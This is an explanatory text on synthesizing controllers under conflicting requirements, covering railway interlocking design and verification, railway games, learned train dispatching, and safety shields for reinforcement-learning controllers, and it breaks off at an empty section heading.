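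An average also doesn't show how long each process waits. In a constant tie, a controller that serves process 1 for a thousand steps and then process 2 for a thousand is as far from each requirement as one that alternates at every step. Černý and colleagues use long blocks like these to prove that, under their simplest error model, two contradictory requirements always have a compromise that is closer to each of them than they are to each other. An engineer who cares about waiting times should limit them with a separate rule.

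### When the worst case is hopeless

Grades and distances both depend on the worst run, which makes them useless for comparing mine pump controllers when the methane rule is hard and the water rule is soft. The environment can keep high water and methane in the mine forever, and the pump must then stay off forever. Every controller that obeys the methane rule therefore gets the lowest grade for the water rule. With a penalty of 1 for each step in which the pump should have run, every such controller also has a distance of 1. A controller that never pumps scores the same as one that pumps whenever the air is clear.

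Best-effort synthesis avoids this by also comparing how controllers perform against other environments. *Best-Effort Synthesis*, by Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, defines one strategy as strictly better than another if it reaches the goal against every environment that the other can handle, and against at least one more. A strategy is best-effort if no strategy is strictly better. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* contrasts best-effort strategies with robust synthesis, which satisfies the guarantees as well as possible against the worst environment. Best-effort strategies instead improve the chances of satisfying all the guarantees when the environment is friendly.

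At any point in a run, the history so far is winning if the controller can still force success, pending if success depends on the environment, and losing if success is no longer possible. A best-effort strategy has to win from every winning history and keep success possible from every pending one. So the pump has to run after high water until high water and methane first occur together, because the environment might never produce both at once.

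Such a strategy always exists. The algorithm solves one game against the environment and another in which the environment cooperates. It uses the winning strategy wherever one exists and the cooperative strategy everywhere else. The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, like ordinary LTL synthesis.

Damm and Finkbeiner, in *Automatic Compositional Synthesis of Distributed Systems*, study a stronger notion, the dominant strategy, which satisfies the specification on every input sequence on which any alternative would have satisfied it. Some specifications have no dominant strategy. For example, suppose output $b$ must be on now exactly if input $a$ will be on at the next step. Whichever value the controller picks for $b$, the other may turn out to be correct, but both choices are still best-effort. Deciding whether a dominant strategy exists is also 2EXPTIME-complete.

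The two-process arbiter has a dominant strategy if it sees the requests before it answers. It must grant every lone request immediately, because the two processes might never request together. Once they do, no strategy can satisfy the specification on that run, so the arbiter's strategy remains dominant whatever it does next, even if it ignores both processes forever or grants the resource to both at the same time.

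*Synthesizing Good-Enough Strategies for LTLf Specifications* (2021) discusses a closely related notion, which for ordinary LTL reduces to meeting the formula $(\exists O\,\varphi)\rightarrow\varphi$. This means that if some sequence of outputs $O$ would satisfy the specification $\varphi$ on the given inputs, the controller must satisfy it. For the arbiter, such outputs exist exactly when there are no ties, so the formula becomes

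$$G\,\neg(r_1\wedge r_2)\rightarrow\varphi.$$

This is the same as assuming that the two requests never coincide. An engineer who chooses this method makes an assumption like the one in the original mine pump specification, but doesn't write it down.

Enforcing mutual exclusion separately on every run removes the worst outcome. The engineer can then add weaker goals that apply after a tie. De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2025) study tiered goals in *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains*, and note that a best-effort strategy enforces a goal as soon as the environment's behaviour makes this possible. For the arbiter, a suitable lower tier would be that every request is eventually granted, because the arbiter can still satisfy this goal after the first tie has broken the stricter rule.

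### What the engineer must supply

| Method | The engineer supplies | Result in a constant tie | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priorities | An order | One process gets every grant | The controller may neglect a low-ranked requirement even when it could meet it |
| Maximum realizability | Hard and soft requirements, with optional relaxations and weights | Both processes get grants again and again | A good grade sets no limit on waiting times |
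| Simulation distances | An error model for each requirement | Each process gets half the grants | Rare failures disappear in the average |
| Dominant or best-effort strategies | Nothing beyond the specification | Anything is allowed | The guarantee ends at the first unavoidable violation |

A priority order is the easiest of these inputs to defend. Engineers can explain why preventing an explosion comes before preventing a flood, but they would struggle to justify a penalty of 10 rather than 5. When they need numbers, they should vary them and check how the controller changes. The result of maximum realizability is easier to inspect than a single weighted total because each grade corresponds to a temporal formula that the controller satisfies.

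### Why collision avoidance should stay hard

If the penalty for a collision is finite, enough gains elsewhere can outweigh it, as with penalties in reinforcement learning. A scheduling experiment by Černý and colleagues shows the same effect. Two tasks had hard deadlines, for which any delay counts as catastrophic, and missing one incurred a penalty of 10. A third task had a soft deadline, with a penalty for each step it was late. When that penalty was 1, the scheduler prioritized the two hard deadlines. When it was 5, it prioritized the soft one, because two steps of lateness then carried the same total penalty as a missed hard deadline.

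Long-run averages are worse still, because a finite number of errors doesn't change them. A controller that causes one collision and then behaves perfectly has a distance of 0 if the error model penalizes only the collision itself.

Grades have a similar problem. The second-highest grade for "trains never collide" would mean that collisions eventually stop. Suppose an engineer makes the arbiter's exclusion rule soft, alongside the two request rules, with weights of 9, 3 and 1. A controller that never grants both processes at once and alternates in ties earns 13 for exclusion and 9 for each process, for a total of 31. Another controller grants every request from process 1 and, in a constant tie, every second request from process 2 as well. It repeatedly breaks the exclusion rule but also earns 31, with 13 for process 1 and 9 for each of the other two rules.

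All of the methods can accommodate a hard rule. In maximum realizability, the engineer lists collision avoidance among the hard requirements. With simulation distances, the error model can assign an infinite penalty to a violation and to every step after it, so a single collision makes the distance infinite. For a shield, the engineer can compute the winning region from the collision rules alone and apply any of the ranking methods to the actions that stay inside it.

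The hard requirements still have to be realizable together, so the mine pump's two rules can't both be hard if high water and methane can coincide.

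## Railway interlocking when two trains request conflicting routes

In railway signalling, collision avoidance is a hard rule, while any train's request can be refused. The interlocking enforces this by controlling a station's points and signals and refusing any route that could bring two trains into conflict. It sits between the track and the people who direct traffic, much as a shield sits between a plant and its learned controller. The main difference is that engineers usually write an interlocking's rules by hand and check them afterwards.

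### Tracks, points, signals and routes

Station track consists of short sections, each with an electrical track circuit that detects whether a train is there. If the circuit fails, the section counts as occupied. Points, also called switches, are movable rails that guide a train from one track to another, and signals show drivers whether they may proceed. A route is a path from one signal to the next and the positions its points must have.

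An interlocking table lists the conditions for setting each route and also serves as a legal agreement between the railway and its contractor. *Experience using Coloured Petri Nets to Model Railway Interlocking Tables* (Vanit-Anunchai, 2014) shows part of the table for Panthong, a double-track station in Thailand. The row for one arriving route, which ends at signal 17, lists six conflicting routes that may not be set at the same time as this one. The row also requires point 101 to be in its normal position and eight track circuits to be clear.

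Two routes conflict if they share a section, need the same point in different positions, or lead to the same platform from opposite ends. *Verification of railway interlocking* (Limbrée, Cappart and colleagues, 2016) describes how the interlocking at Braine-l'Alleud in Belgium prevents head-on collisions at platforms. Each platform has two locks, one for each direction. Setting a route from one end closes a lock that blocks every route from the other end, and the lock opens again when the train has reached the platform.

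Some conflicts arise only if a driver makes a mistake. At Panthong, a train arriving at signal 17 could run past the red light and hit a departing train at point 102, just beyond the signal. The table therefore keeps point 102 in its normal position while the arriving route is set, which engineers call flank protection. The departing route needs the same point reversed, so the interlocking can't set both routes, even though neither is listed as conflicting with the other.

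### From request to release

Busard, Cappart and colleagues (2015), in *Verification of railway interlocking systems*, describe how the interlocking handles a route at Namêche, a Belgian station with 14 routes. With some details from Panthong and Braine-l'Alleud, the life of a route looks like this:

1. A signaller requests the route.
2. The interlocking checks that no other route has reserved the points and sections it needs.
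3. It moves the points to the right positions and locks them.
4. It compares the position that each point reports with the position it commanded.
5. If the track is clear, it turns the route's entry signal green.
6. If a train is already approaching the green signal, the signaller can no longer cancel the route in the normal way, because the driver might not be able to stop. At Panthong, an emergency cancellation takes effect only after four minutes.
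7. When the train enters the route, the signal returns to red, so a second train can't use the same permission.
8. The interlocking unlocks the route once the train has passed. In large stations it does this section by section, so that another train can use a point before the first one has left the whole route.

### Two requests for crossing routes

Suppose routes A and B cross, and a train is waiting for each. Let $\text{req}_A$ mean that a train is waiting for route A, $\text{set}_A$ that the interlocking has reserved the route, and $\text{done}_A$ that the train has left it. Two safety rules follow from the description above. The interlocking never sets both routes at once, and it keeps a route set until the train has left:

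$$G\,\neg(\text{set}_A\wedge\text{set}_B),\qquad G\big((\text{set}_A\wedge\neg\text{done}_A)\rightarrow X\,\text{set}_A\big),$$

with the same holding rule for B. The wording that causes a contradiction is a promise of immediate service:

$$G(\text{req}_A\rightarrow X\,\text{set}_A)\qquad\text{and}\qquad G(\text{req}_B\rightarrow X\,\text{set}_B).$$

As with the arbiter, these promises clash when both requests arrive in the same step. Assuming that requests never coincide would remove the clash for the arbiter, but not here. If the train on route A needs 90 seconds to clear the crossing and the other train requests route B after 30 seconds, the holding rule keeps A set while the promise to B requires setting B at once. The railway could keep both promises only if the trains always came at least 90 seconds apart.

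Changing the promise to $G(\text{req}_A\rightarrow F\,\text{set}_A)$, so that each train eventually gets its route, helps but isn't sufficient, because a train may break down on the crossing and block the other route forever. The specification also needs the assumption that once a route is set for a train, the train eventually leaves it, $G(\text{set}_A\rightarrow F\,\text{done}_A)$.

That assumption is risky in a model of a whole station, because a train can leave the crossing only if the next signal is green. A synthesis tool could return a controller that keeps the next signal red, which makes the assumption fail, so the controller no longer has to grant any routes. The robot in the maze made its assumption fail in the same way, by parking where the other robot had to go. A better assumption is that a train moves on if the signal ahead of it stays green.

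A real interlocking avoids the contradiction because its rules only restrict when it may set a route and never require it to set one. Keeping every signal red would satisfy all of them. In the model of Busard and colleagues, only one route command can arrive per step, so two competing requests can't arrive together. The first request locks the shared points, and the second then fails the check in step 2. The interlocking guarantees that the trains don't collide, but the decision about which train goes first has to be made outside it.

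### Refusing, queueing, alternating and ranking

There are several ways to make that decision, and each can leave a train waiting forever under different conditions:

| Rule | What happens to the other train | How a train can wait forever |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse one request | Someone has to request its route again | Requests for the crossing route keep arriving first |
| Queue in order of arrival | It goes after the trains ahead of it | A train ahead of it never moves |
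| Alternate strictly | It has the next turn | The next turn belongs to a route with no more trains |
| Rank by timetable | It waits for a gap between higher-ranked trains | No gap is ever long enough |

Ranking trains by priority seems the most natural rule for a railway, but it can leave a low-priority train waiting forever (starvation) even in ordinary traffic. Suppose an express passes every four minutes and occupies the crossing for two. If no express may wait, a freight train that needs three minutes never crosses, because the gaps last only two. An engineer can prevent this by limiting how many trains may overtake a waiting one, for example to three. Such a limit is a safety property, so a shield can enforce it.

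Queueing is fairer, but a slow train that arrives just before an express delays the express. A single queue for a whole station can also hold up trains unnecessarily, because the first train in the queue may be waiting for an occupied platform while the next one has a free path. Strict alternation is a poor choice when traffic is uneven. If ten trains are waiting on route A and none on route B, the crossing stands empty after the first train passes. Alternating only when trains are waiting on both routes avoids this.

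None of these rules prevents deadlock. At a station with two platforms on a single-track line, two eastbound trains may be standing at the platforms, waiting to enter the line to the east, while a westbound train on that line waits for a platform. The interlocking correctly refuses all three requests. No train can move, so it makes no difference which train has priority.

Vanit-Anunchai calls such situations safe deadlocks, meaning that no trains collide but the traffic can't proceed. His model of Panthong produced too many to inspect them all in practice. He reduced their number by adding two procedures that signallers normally carry out themselves, automatic route setting and automatic route cancelling. With automatic setting, a command for a preselected route goes to the interlocking only once a train has reached the track in front of the entry signal, so routes don't lock points for trains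 that are still far away.

In the two-platform station, the mistake was letting the second eastbound train in while a westbound train was on its way. Preventing it takes a rule about the whole area, such as never letting trains in one direction fill every platform while a train is coming the other way. More generally, a controller could avoid every state from which the trains can no longer all reach their destinations. This is also a safety property, but checking it requires a much larger model than checking for collisions at one crossing. Railways usually assign it to a separate layer of dispatchers and scheduling systems that plan the traffic.

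### How engineers design and verify interlockings

Belgian railways have used a computer-based interlocking called SSI since 1992. Its general software is the same everywhere, and engineers prepare the data for each station by hand. According to Busard and colleagues, the expert who wrote the data tests whether the system responds properly to commands. An independent tester then tries every command with all possible values of the conditions that should affect it, and the engineer in charge reviews the data.

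These tests easily catch a missing condition for a green light. Errors that depend on several commands at once are much harder to find, because the number of combinations grows quickly. Even the 14 routes at Namêche form 91 pairs and 364 groups of three, and the result can also depend on the order of the commands and the positions of the trains.

Busard and colleagues automatically translated the station's data into a formal model and ran a model checker, a program that examines every state the model can reach. They wrote 139 properties by hand from the track layout, so that a mistake in the data could not also end up in the properties. Some properties directly ruled out collisions and derailments. Others concerned individual routes and points, because a simulated collision doesn't show which line of the data caused it.

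The method was tested with deliberate errors. One error gave a point the wrong lock, and the checker found a sequence in which the point moved under a train. Another omitted the lock on part of a route, and the checker found a head-on collision. The checker could also list the routes that can be set together. Namêche has 32 compatible groups of three routes and none of four. An engineer can compare such a list with the layout to find pairs that should conflict but don't.

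Most of the properties took less than 15 minutes to check. The seven that involved changes over time took about 100 hours with the standard algorithm and 10 with a customized one. At Braine-l'Alleud, a larger station with 32 routes, the same kind of checker did not finish within a day. When Limbrée and colleagues allowed commands for only half of the routes, it took six days. A newer algorithm that doesn't have to list every reachable state checked ten properties of the whole station in 80 seconds.

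They also split the station into two nearly symmetrical halves, which interact mainly through the platform locks. Call the two locks for a platform $a$ and $b$. The checker proves that $a is closed and $b$ is open whenever the left half shows green for a route to the platform, and that the reverse is true whenever the right half does. The two halves can't both show green for the same platform, because each lock would have to be open and closed at once. The proof therefore doesn't have to consider every combination of states in the two halves.

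Cimatti, Griggio and Redondi (2024) aim to verify the rules once for a whole class of stations. Their paper, *Towards the verification of a generic interlocking logic*, describes a design environment from RFI, the company that manages the Italian rail network. Signalling engineers write the rules in a restricted form of natural language, with sentences such as "Check that all the track segments of the routes are in a free state." A tool translates the rules into executable code, and engineers then add the layout of a particular station. Verifying the code for even one station proved too slow because the configured program was so large.

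Cimatti and colleagues instead tried to prove that two incompatible routes are never active together, for any number of tracks and routes. They used a much simplified interlocking that activates a route only if all its tracks are free, then locks those tracks. The property can't be proved just by showing that no action breaks it, because if route A were active while its tracks were still marked free, the interlocking could also activate an incompatible route B. An active route's tracks are never marked free in practice, but the proof has to show this.

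The missing step is that an active route never uses a free track, which a model checker found in less than a second. This completes the proof because if route A is active, none of its tracks are free, and route B shares at least one of them, so B fails the check. Applying this to RFI's full rules is still a research problem, since real tracks and routes have many more variables.

When verification fails, engineers have to work out why. Eriksson notes in *Why does it fail?* (2026) that a counterexample typically contains thousands or even millions of yes-or-no variables. His method picks out the facts most likely to matter and expresses them in railway terms, such as which signal is green and which route is locked. If the interlocking omits a necessary check of a status signal, for example, the explanation could point to that signal.

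### Railway games

*Safe and Time-Optimal Control for Railway Games* (Karra, Larsen and colleagues, 2019) computes safe signal settings from the track layout instead of checking a finished design. It models a station as a game in which each train has a fixed direction and a target section. The environment decides which trains reach the end of their current sections, possibly several at once. The controller then sets the points and lights. Trains move into the next section on green and wait on red. The controller may not turn a light red if a train is already moving towards it on green. The controller loses if two trains are ever in the same section.

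The safety game does not model time. A train may cross a section instantly or stay there forever, so a safe strategy remains safe at any train speed and even if a train breaks down. The tool Uppaal Stratego computes the most permissive safe strategy, which plays the same role as the water tank's shield.

In the next stage, each train takes a random time to cross each section, and the tool uses reinforcement learning to find a fast strategy among the safe ones. The learner simulates many runs and tries to minimize the total time, with a bonus of 150 time units for bringing a train to its target. A run lasts at most 151 units, so the learner gains more from getting a train to its target than from getting it there early. The learner can choose only settings that the safe strategy allows.

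#### A worked example with two trains

In the example, an eastbound train can reach its target by the main line or by a shortcut. The main line has four sections with average crossing times of 2, 2, 7 and 2 units, 13 in total. The shortcut has five sections with averages of 2, 1, 4, 1 and 2 units, 10 in total. A westbound train starts in the slowest section of the shortcut and takes an average of 4 units to leave it and another 2 to reach its own target.

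Karra and colleagues first consider a careless strategy in which all lights are green and the controller switches a point when either train reaches the end of its starting section. This keeps the eastbound train off the shortcut, but the westbound train can still run through the shortcut and into the section where the eastbound train still is.

The crossing times have exponential distributions, so a train with an average time of $m$ has a rate of $1/m$, and the chance that one train finishes before another is its share of their combined rate. A crash happens if the westbound train finishes its starting section and then a connecting section, with averages of 4 and 1, before the eastbound train finishes its own, with an average of 2:

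$$\frac{1/4}{1/4+1/2}\cdot\frac{1}{1+1/2}=\frac13\cdot\frac23=\frac29.$$

The two chances can be multiplied because the travel times are exponentially distributed, so the eastbound train's remaining time has the same distribution however long it has already been travelling.

A simple safe strategy sends both trains straight to their targets and takes 13 units by the paper's measure. An adaptive strategy sends the eastbound train through the shortcut if the westbound train has left it by the time the eastbound train reaches the junction, and along the main line otherwise. Waiting for the shortcut to clear isn't worthwhile, because the wait averages 4 units and the rest of the shortcut takes 8, for a total of 12, compared with 11 for the rest of the main line.

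Karra and colleagues calculate the adaptive strategy's time as $\frac79\cdot13+\frac29\cdot10\approx12.3$. But $\frac29$ is the probability that the westbound train clears two sections in time, and the adaptive strategy requires it to clear only one, which has probability $\frac13$. The result should therefore be $\frac23\cdot13+\frac13\cdot10=12$.

These figures also slightly underestimate the expected time until both trains have arrived. The paper calculates each train's expected time and takes the larger, which is always the eastbound train's, but the westbound train is occasionally slow enough to arrive last. Allowing for this, the expected time of the later arrival is about 13.8 units with the simple strategy and 12.8 with the adaptive one, so the adaptive strategy still saves about one unit.

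#### Lyngby and Aalborg

Karra and colleagues tested the method on models of two Danish stations. Lyngby has 11 sections, 14 lights and 6 points, and Aalborg has 26 sections, 41 lights and 14 points. The table gives the computing times in seconds, where the figures for learning include the time for the safe strategy:

| Trains | Lyngby, safe strategy | Lyngby, with learning | Aalborg, safe strategy | Aalborg, with learning |
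|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 66.79 | 0.24 | 650.53 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 143.86 | 16.57 | 1,501.46 |
| 4 | 3.37 | 244.38 | 858.91 | 3,990.49 |
| 5 | 55.93 | 382.33 | Timeout | – |

The time needed to compute the safe strategy grows exponentially with the number of trains. At Aalborg, each additional train multiplied it by more than 50, so computing a strategy for five trains might have taken around twelve hours. Karra and colleagues say that more than three trains should rarely approach even a station of this size at once. The Aalborg case was also hard because every train had to cross the station and the other trains' paths.

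The safe strategy alone dispatched trains poorly. In most of 1,000 simulated runs at Lyngby with five trains, one of the trains had not arrived after eight minutes, even though the controller had to give at least one train a green light whenever it set the lights. After learning, the same train arrived in 1.6 minutes on average. The safe strategy allows many pointless settings, and before learning the controller does not favor the useful ones.

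The model leaves out several things that an interlocking has to handle. It assumes that trains pass over points instantly, so it can't be used to check for a point moving under a train, as Busard and colleagues do. Each train occupies only one section at a time, although real trains can span several. The model also assumes that every driver obeys the signals, so it doesn't need flank protection. The Aalborg model omits the cargo tracks, and the crossing times at both stations are estimates from online maps and assumed speeds. Karra and colleagues credit a reviewer with finding a problem in their original model that could have made the controller unsafe. The synthesis tool could not have found this problem, as with a delay missing from the tank's model.

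### Allowing more trains to move at once

A safe controller can also be needlessly restrictive. *Adapting Behaviors via Reactive Synthesis* (Amram, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) considers an old signalling system that never shows more than one green light at a junction. They synthesize a second controller that reads the old system's output and turns as many signals green as it safely can. A signal must be green exactly when the signals of all overlapping tracks are red.

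In the layout, tracks 1 to 4 all overlap one another, as do tracks 3 to 6, and so on. With six tracks, signal 1 or 2 can be green at the same time as signal 5 or 6, but signal 3 or 4 must be green alone. The new controller can therefore often let two trains move where the old controller allowed only one.

Maximizing the number of green lights could starve tracks 3 and 4, because the controller could keep switching between the pairs. The specification rules this out by requiring the new system to turn a signal green infinitely often if the old system does, and at least once every $m$ steps if the old system does. The new system thus keeps the fairness of the old one without anyone having to write down a priority order.

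Each of these requirements has the form "if certain inputs recur forever, certain outputs must recur forever". The old system's signals never restrict which signals the new controller can set next. Amram and colleagues use this independence to check realizability in a number of symbolic steps proportional to the number of states plus the length of the specification. The new controller can fall behind the old one for any finite time and still catch up, so it doesn't have to account for every possible timing of the inputs.

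With $m=2$, their tool took 0.11 seconds for two tracks, 40.8 seconds for eight and 219 seconds for nine, but did not reliably finish ten within the ten-minute limit. With $m=3$, the largest case it finished was eight tracks, which took 102 seconds. Strix, the general LTL tool, took more than six minutes for two tracks and did not finish three within the limit.

This controller could not replace an interlocking, because the example models signals but not trains. Nothing prevents a signal from turning green while a train that passed an earlier green light is still on an overlapping track. Adding the holding rule from the crossing example would prevent this. But the controller would then have to respond to the trains' movements as well as the old system's signals, and the fast algorithm might no longer apply.

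### Learned dispatching and driving

Dispatching suits a learned controller because an interlocking can prevent its mistakes from causing collisions. The German rail initiative Digitale Schiene Deutschland is developing such a controller, the Capacity & Traffic Management System, to plan timetables and reroute trains after disruptions. Deutsche Bahn and the AI company InstaDeep have worked on it since 2019. Digitale Schiene Deutschland (2022) announced a partnership of up to seven years, with the eventual aim of managing up to 40,000 trains a day.

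In *Intelligent Railway Capacity and Traffic Management Using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider, Roets and colleagues tested a prototype in 2024 in a detailed simulation of the rail network around Magdeburg, with 29 stations and 343 kilometres of track. A shared neural network controls each train separately. It observes the tracks ahead of the train and a summary of distant trains, then chooses a speed and sets the next points. It earns one point for each scheduled stop and one for reaching the destination.

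Schneider and colleagues compared it with a greedy dispatcher that runs every train at full speed and picks randomly among the paths to its destination. The table gives the share of journeys completed:

| Scenario | Learned dispatcher | Greedy dispatcher |
|---|---|---|
| One busy station, 10 trains | 100% | 69% |
| Whole network, 17 to 41 trains | 94% | 14% |
| Whole network with a blocked track | 94% | 16% |

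The greedy dispatcher failed mostly because its trains got stuck in congestion and deadlocks. The learned dispatcher avoided most of these, and rerouted trains not directly affected by the blocked track to make room for those that were. It took less than 30 seconds to produce schedules covering an average of 42 minutes of traffic. But the greedy dispatcher is easy to beat, since it never makes one train wait for another. A comparison with human dispatchers or a conventional optimization program would be a better test of whether the system is ready for use.

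The learned dispatcher sends requests to set points and let trains move, and a separate interlocking, the Advanced Protection System, checks them, so the dispatcher is not responsible for preventing collisions. It still has to take the safety rules into account, because a plan is useless if the interlocking refuses many of its requests. The interlocking does not help with the 6 per cent of journeys that remained incomplete, and a deadlock on a real railway would strand passengers.

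Earlier prototypes had handled larger networks. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Artificial Intelligence as a game changer for Capacity and Traffic Management* (2022) reports prototypes that produced plans for at least 300 trains on more than 3,000 kilometres of track, with computing time roughly proportional to problem size. These networks are much larger than any Karra and colleagues could handle, but the plans come without a proof that the trains will arrive. In mid-2026, Digitale Schiene Deutschland still described using AI to manage traffic across the German network as something for the future.

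A learned controller can also drive an individual train. Many earlier systems only penalized speeding or capped the speed at the limit. *How to ensure a safe control strategy?* (Zhao, 2023) instead adds a shield that uses a search tree to replace unsafe actions after the controller chooses them. In the paper's example, the limit is 120 km/h, and the train can accelerate, coast or brake. Between stations, its speed must stay within 1 to 119 km/h, and it must coast when switching between accelerating and braking.

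These rules interact in the same way as those for the tank's valve. A train accelerating at 118 km/h can't brake in the next step, and on a downhill stretch it may pass the limit while coasting, so the shield has to stop the acceleration earlier. Zhao writes the switching rule as

$$G(\text{acceleration}\rightarrow X(\text{coasting})\;U\;\text{braking}),$$

where $U$ means "until". This is stricter than the rule in words. Wherever one puts the brackets, the step after acceleration must be coasting or braking, so the train could never accelerate for two steps in a row. The intended rule is simply $G(\text{acceleration}\rightarrow X\,\neg\text{braking})$, with a matching rule for the switch from braking to acceleration.

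## Connecting the shield to the learned controller

Zhao's train shield is a post-shield, meaning it replaces an unsafe action after the controller has chosen it. A pre-shield gives the controller a list of safe actions before it chooses. Engineers can build both from the same winning region, and both allow the same actions, but they place different requirements on the learning algorithm.

### Pre-shields and post-shields

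A pre-shield reads the current observation and outputs a set of actions. When the water tank holds 95 litres and the valve has been closed for at least three seconds, the set contains only "close". At 50 litres it contains both settings. After the controller chooses, the shield reads that choice too, so that it can track how long the valve has had its current setting. A post-shield reads the observation and the proposed action, and outputs the proposed action if it is safe or a safe replacement otherwise.

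A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that two popular algorithms, PPO and deep Q-learning, have "masked" versions that do this. Without a masked version, a pre-shield can be hard to add. A post-shield works with any algorithm and even with a controller that has finished training.

Adding a shield only after training can be expensive, though. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) tested this on a car that must follow another as closely as possible without crashing. (It uses "pre-shielding" for a shield that is active during training and "post-shielding" for one added afterwards.) When several safe replacements were available, the shield could pick one in different ways:

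| Shield | Cost | Average interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Added after training, random safe replacement | 11,371 | 13.5 |
| Added after training, fewest interventions | 11,791 | 11.4 |
| Added after training, lowest cost | 10,768 | 17.4 |
| Added after training, controller's preference | 11,493 | 14.6 |
| Active during training | 6,912 | – |

Training with the shield saved 39 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for the best choice of replacement. A controller trained without the shield may learn a strategy that depends on unsafe actions, which the shield then keeps interrupting. It can also propose the same unsafe action repeatedly, making the plant oscillate. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) call this effect "chattering" in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*. Retraining with the shield is probably worthwhile if it is possible.

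### Which action gets the reward

Suppose the tank is at 95 litres, the controller proposes opening the valve, and a post-shield keeps it closed. The plant returns a reward of 2. The controller should record that reward for closing the valve, since closing produced it. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to treat the proposal to open.

The controller can record a punishment for "open", say −10. It then learns to stop proposing "open" at this level, without the tank ever overflowing. Alternatively, it can record the same reward of 2 as for "close". It then values both actions equally and may keep proposing "open" forever, which does no harm as long as the shield keeps replacing it with "close".

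The shield has to stay on after training, whether it acts before or after the controller chooses an action. A controller that gets the same reward for an unsafe action and the shield's replacement has no reason to distinguish them. Punishing the unsafe action gives it a reason, but doesn't guarantee that its final policy is free of unsafe actions. A pre-shielded controller has never tried the forbidden actions, so it hasn't learned to avoid them.

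*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) measured what happens when the shield comes off. The test was a two-player version of the game Snake, in which the snakes compete for apples and try to cut each other off. Some of the shields also charged the learner 100 points for each blocked action. After training, each controller played 1,000 games with a strict shield and 1,000 without any:

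| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield with penalties | 741 | 925 |

Controllers performed about equally well with the shield on, however they had trained, but the one that had trained without it did best when it was off. The penalties narrowed the gap for the others but did not close it, possibly because a learner can connect danger more easily with a crash than with a penalty for a move that might lead to a crash several steps later.

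### Ranked proposals and convergence

In the tank, choosing a replacement is easy because blocking one valve setting leaves only the other. With more actions, an arbitrary safe replacement may be bad for the task. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the controller submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. The shield picks an action itself only if every action on the list is unsafe.

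A ranking can also speed up learning. If all three ranked actions are unsafe, the controller can update its estimates for all of them and for the shield's replacement in one step. In a grid world with a moving opponent, only the learner with three-action rankings and no penalties found the best path. Learners that proposed one action at a time, or received penalties for corrected actions, settled on worse paths.

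A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes also converges with a shield, because the plant and the shield together form another Markov decision process. This argument requires the shield to choose replacement actions by a rule that doesn't change over time, though the rule may be random with fixed probabilities. A shield that repairs its own specification during training would violate this requirement.

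The controller must also observe the shield's state. At 50 litres, whether the shield allows closing the valve depends on how long the valve has been open. If the controller observes only the level, the same action at the same level can have different results that its observations don't explain. Adding the valve's timer to the observations solves this. A rule without memory, such as "never hit a wall", doesn't need this addition if the observation already determines the state of the abstraction.

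Convergence alone doesn't say how good the final controller is. Oh and colleagues prove that a shield need not lower it. They assume that the shield intervenes only when an action could take the plant out of the largest possible safe region, that training starts inside this region, that rewards are bounded, and that neither plant nor shield changes over time. Then, for every state $s$ in the region,

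$$V^*_{\text{shielded}}(s)=V^*_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

The left side is the best expected return of any policy acting through the shield, and the right side is the best expected return of any safe policy. The left side is at least as large as the right because the shield leaves safe policies unchanged. It can't be larger because the actions that reach the plant form a safe policy whatever the original policy proposes, so the two sides are equal. The controller reaches this best return only if the same shield stays on in operation.

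Subtracting a penalty for each correction doesn't change this optimum either, because the best safe policy never needs correcting and so is never penalized. But the theorem is about the policy that learning eventually reaches, and real training stops sooner, as the worse paths in the grid world show.

### How shields speed up or stall learning

Alshiekh and colleagues trained controllers for the water tank with Q-learning and SARSA. Both algorithms estimate the long-term reward of each action in each state. Q-learning updates its estimates using the next action with the highest estimated reward, while SARSA uses the next action the controller actually takes. The heater's energy use had several local minima, so a learner could settle on a water level that was good but not the best. Both algorithms reached an optimal policy with and without a post-shield, but much faster with it.

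The two-drone grid experiment in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* used a pre-shield with the masked version of PPO. The shielded learner never violated safety and converged much faster than the unshielded one, though their final rewards, averaged over five runs, were similar. The hard part of the task was avoiding the second drone. The shield handled this, so the learner only had to find an efficient route.

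This suggests that a shield helps most when staying safe is the hard part of the task. In the submarine game of Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield prevented violations but didn't change how well the controller learned. The benefit also depends on the type of learner. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* compared two simple Q-learners that both played Snake with the shield on. The one trained with the shield won 96 of 100 games, and the one trained without it won 54. The neural networks in the table above showed almost no such difference.

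A shield can also make learning worse. It may keep the learner away from unsafe states that would have helped it learn the task, and a shield that is too strict blocks useful actions. In Snake, a shield that forbade even slightly risky moves kept its snake away from some apples, which gave the opponent time to finish first.

Continuous actions bring a further problem, because a shield can give many different proposals the same result. Suppose a valve can open to any setting from 0 to 100 per cent, and the highest safe setting at the moment is 40. A shield that picks the nearest safe setting turns proposals of 50, 70 and 100 into 40. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. Many algorithms for continuous actions have an "actor", which proposes actions, and a "critic", which estimates their value. Training shifts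 the actor towards actions with higher estimates, so if the estimates are all the same, the actor has no direction in which to improve.

In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) found that this can stop learning completely. They trained controllers to balance a pole on a moving cart, with a safety filter that acts as a post-shield. Four of ten runs never learned, scoring between 8 and 32 while the others scored about 136. In a stalled run, the filter mapped 55 per cent of the action range to a single action. The critic's estimates varied by less than 0.001 over the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a successful run.

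A penalty that grows with the size of the correction fixed all four runs. In the valve example, 50 now looks better than 70, and 70 better than 100, so the actor can work its way down to 40. A fixed penalty would leave the three equal. The size of the growing penalty also matters, since one about three times as large left one of the runs only partly recovered. When the critic was trained on the executed actions instead of the proposed ones, one run in ten still stalled, even with the penalty.

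### Shields without a model of the environment

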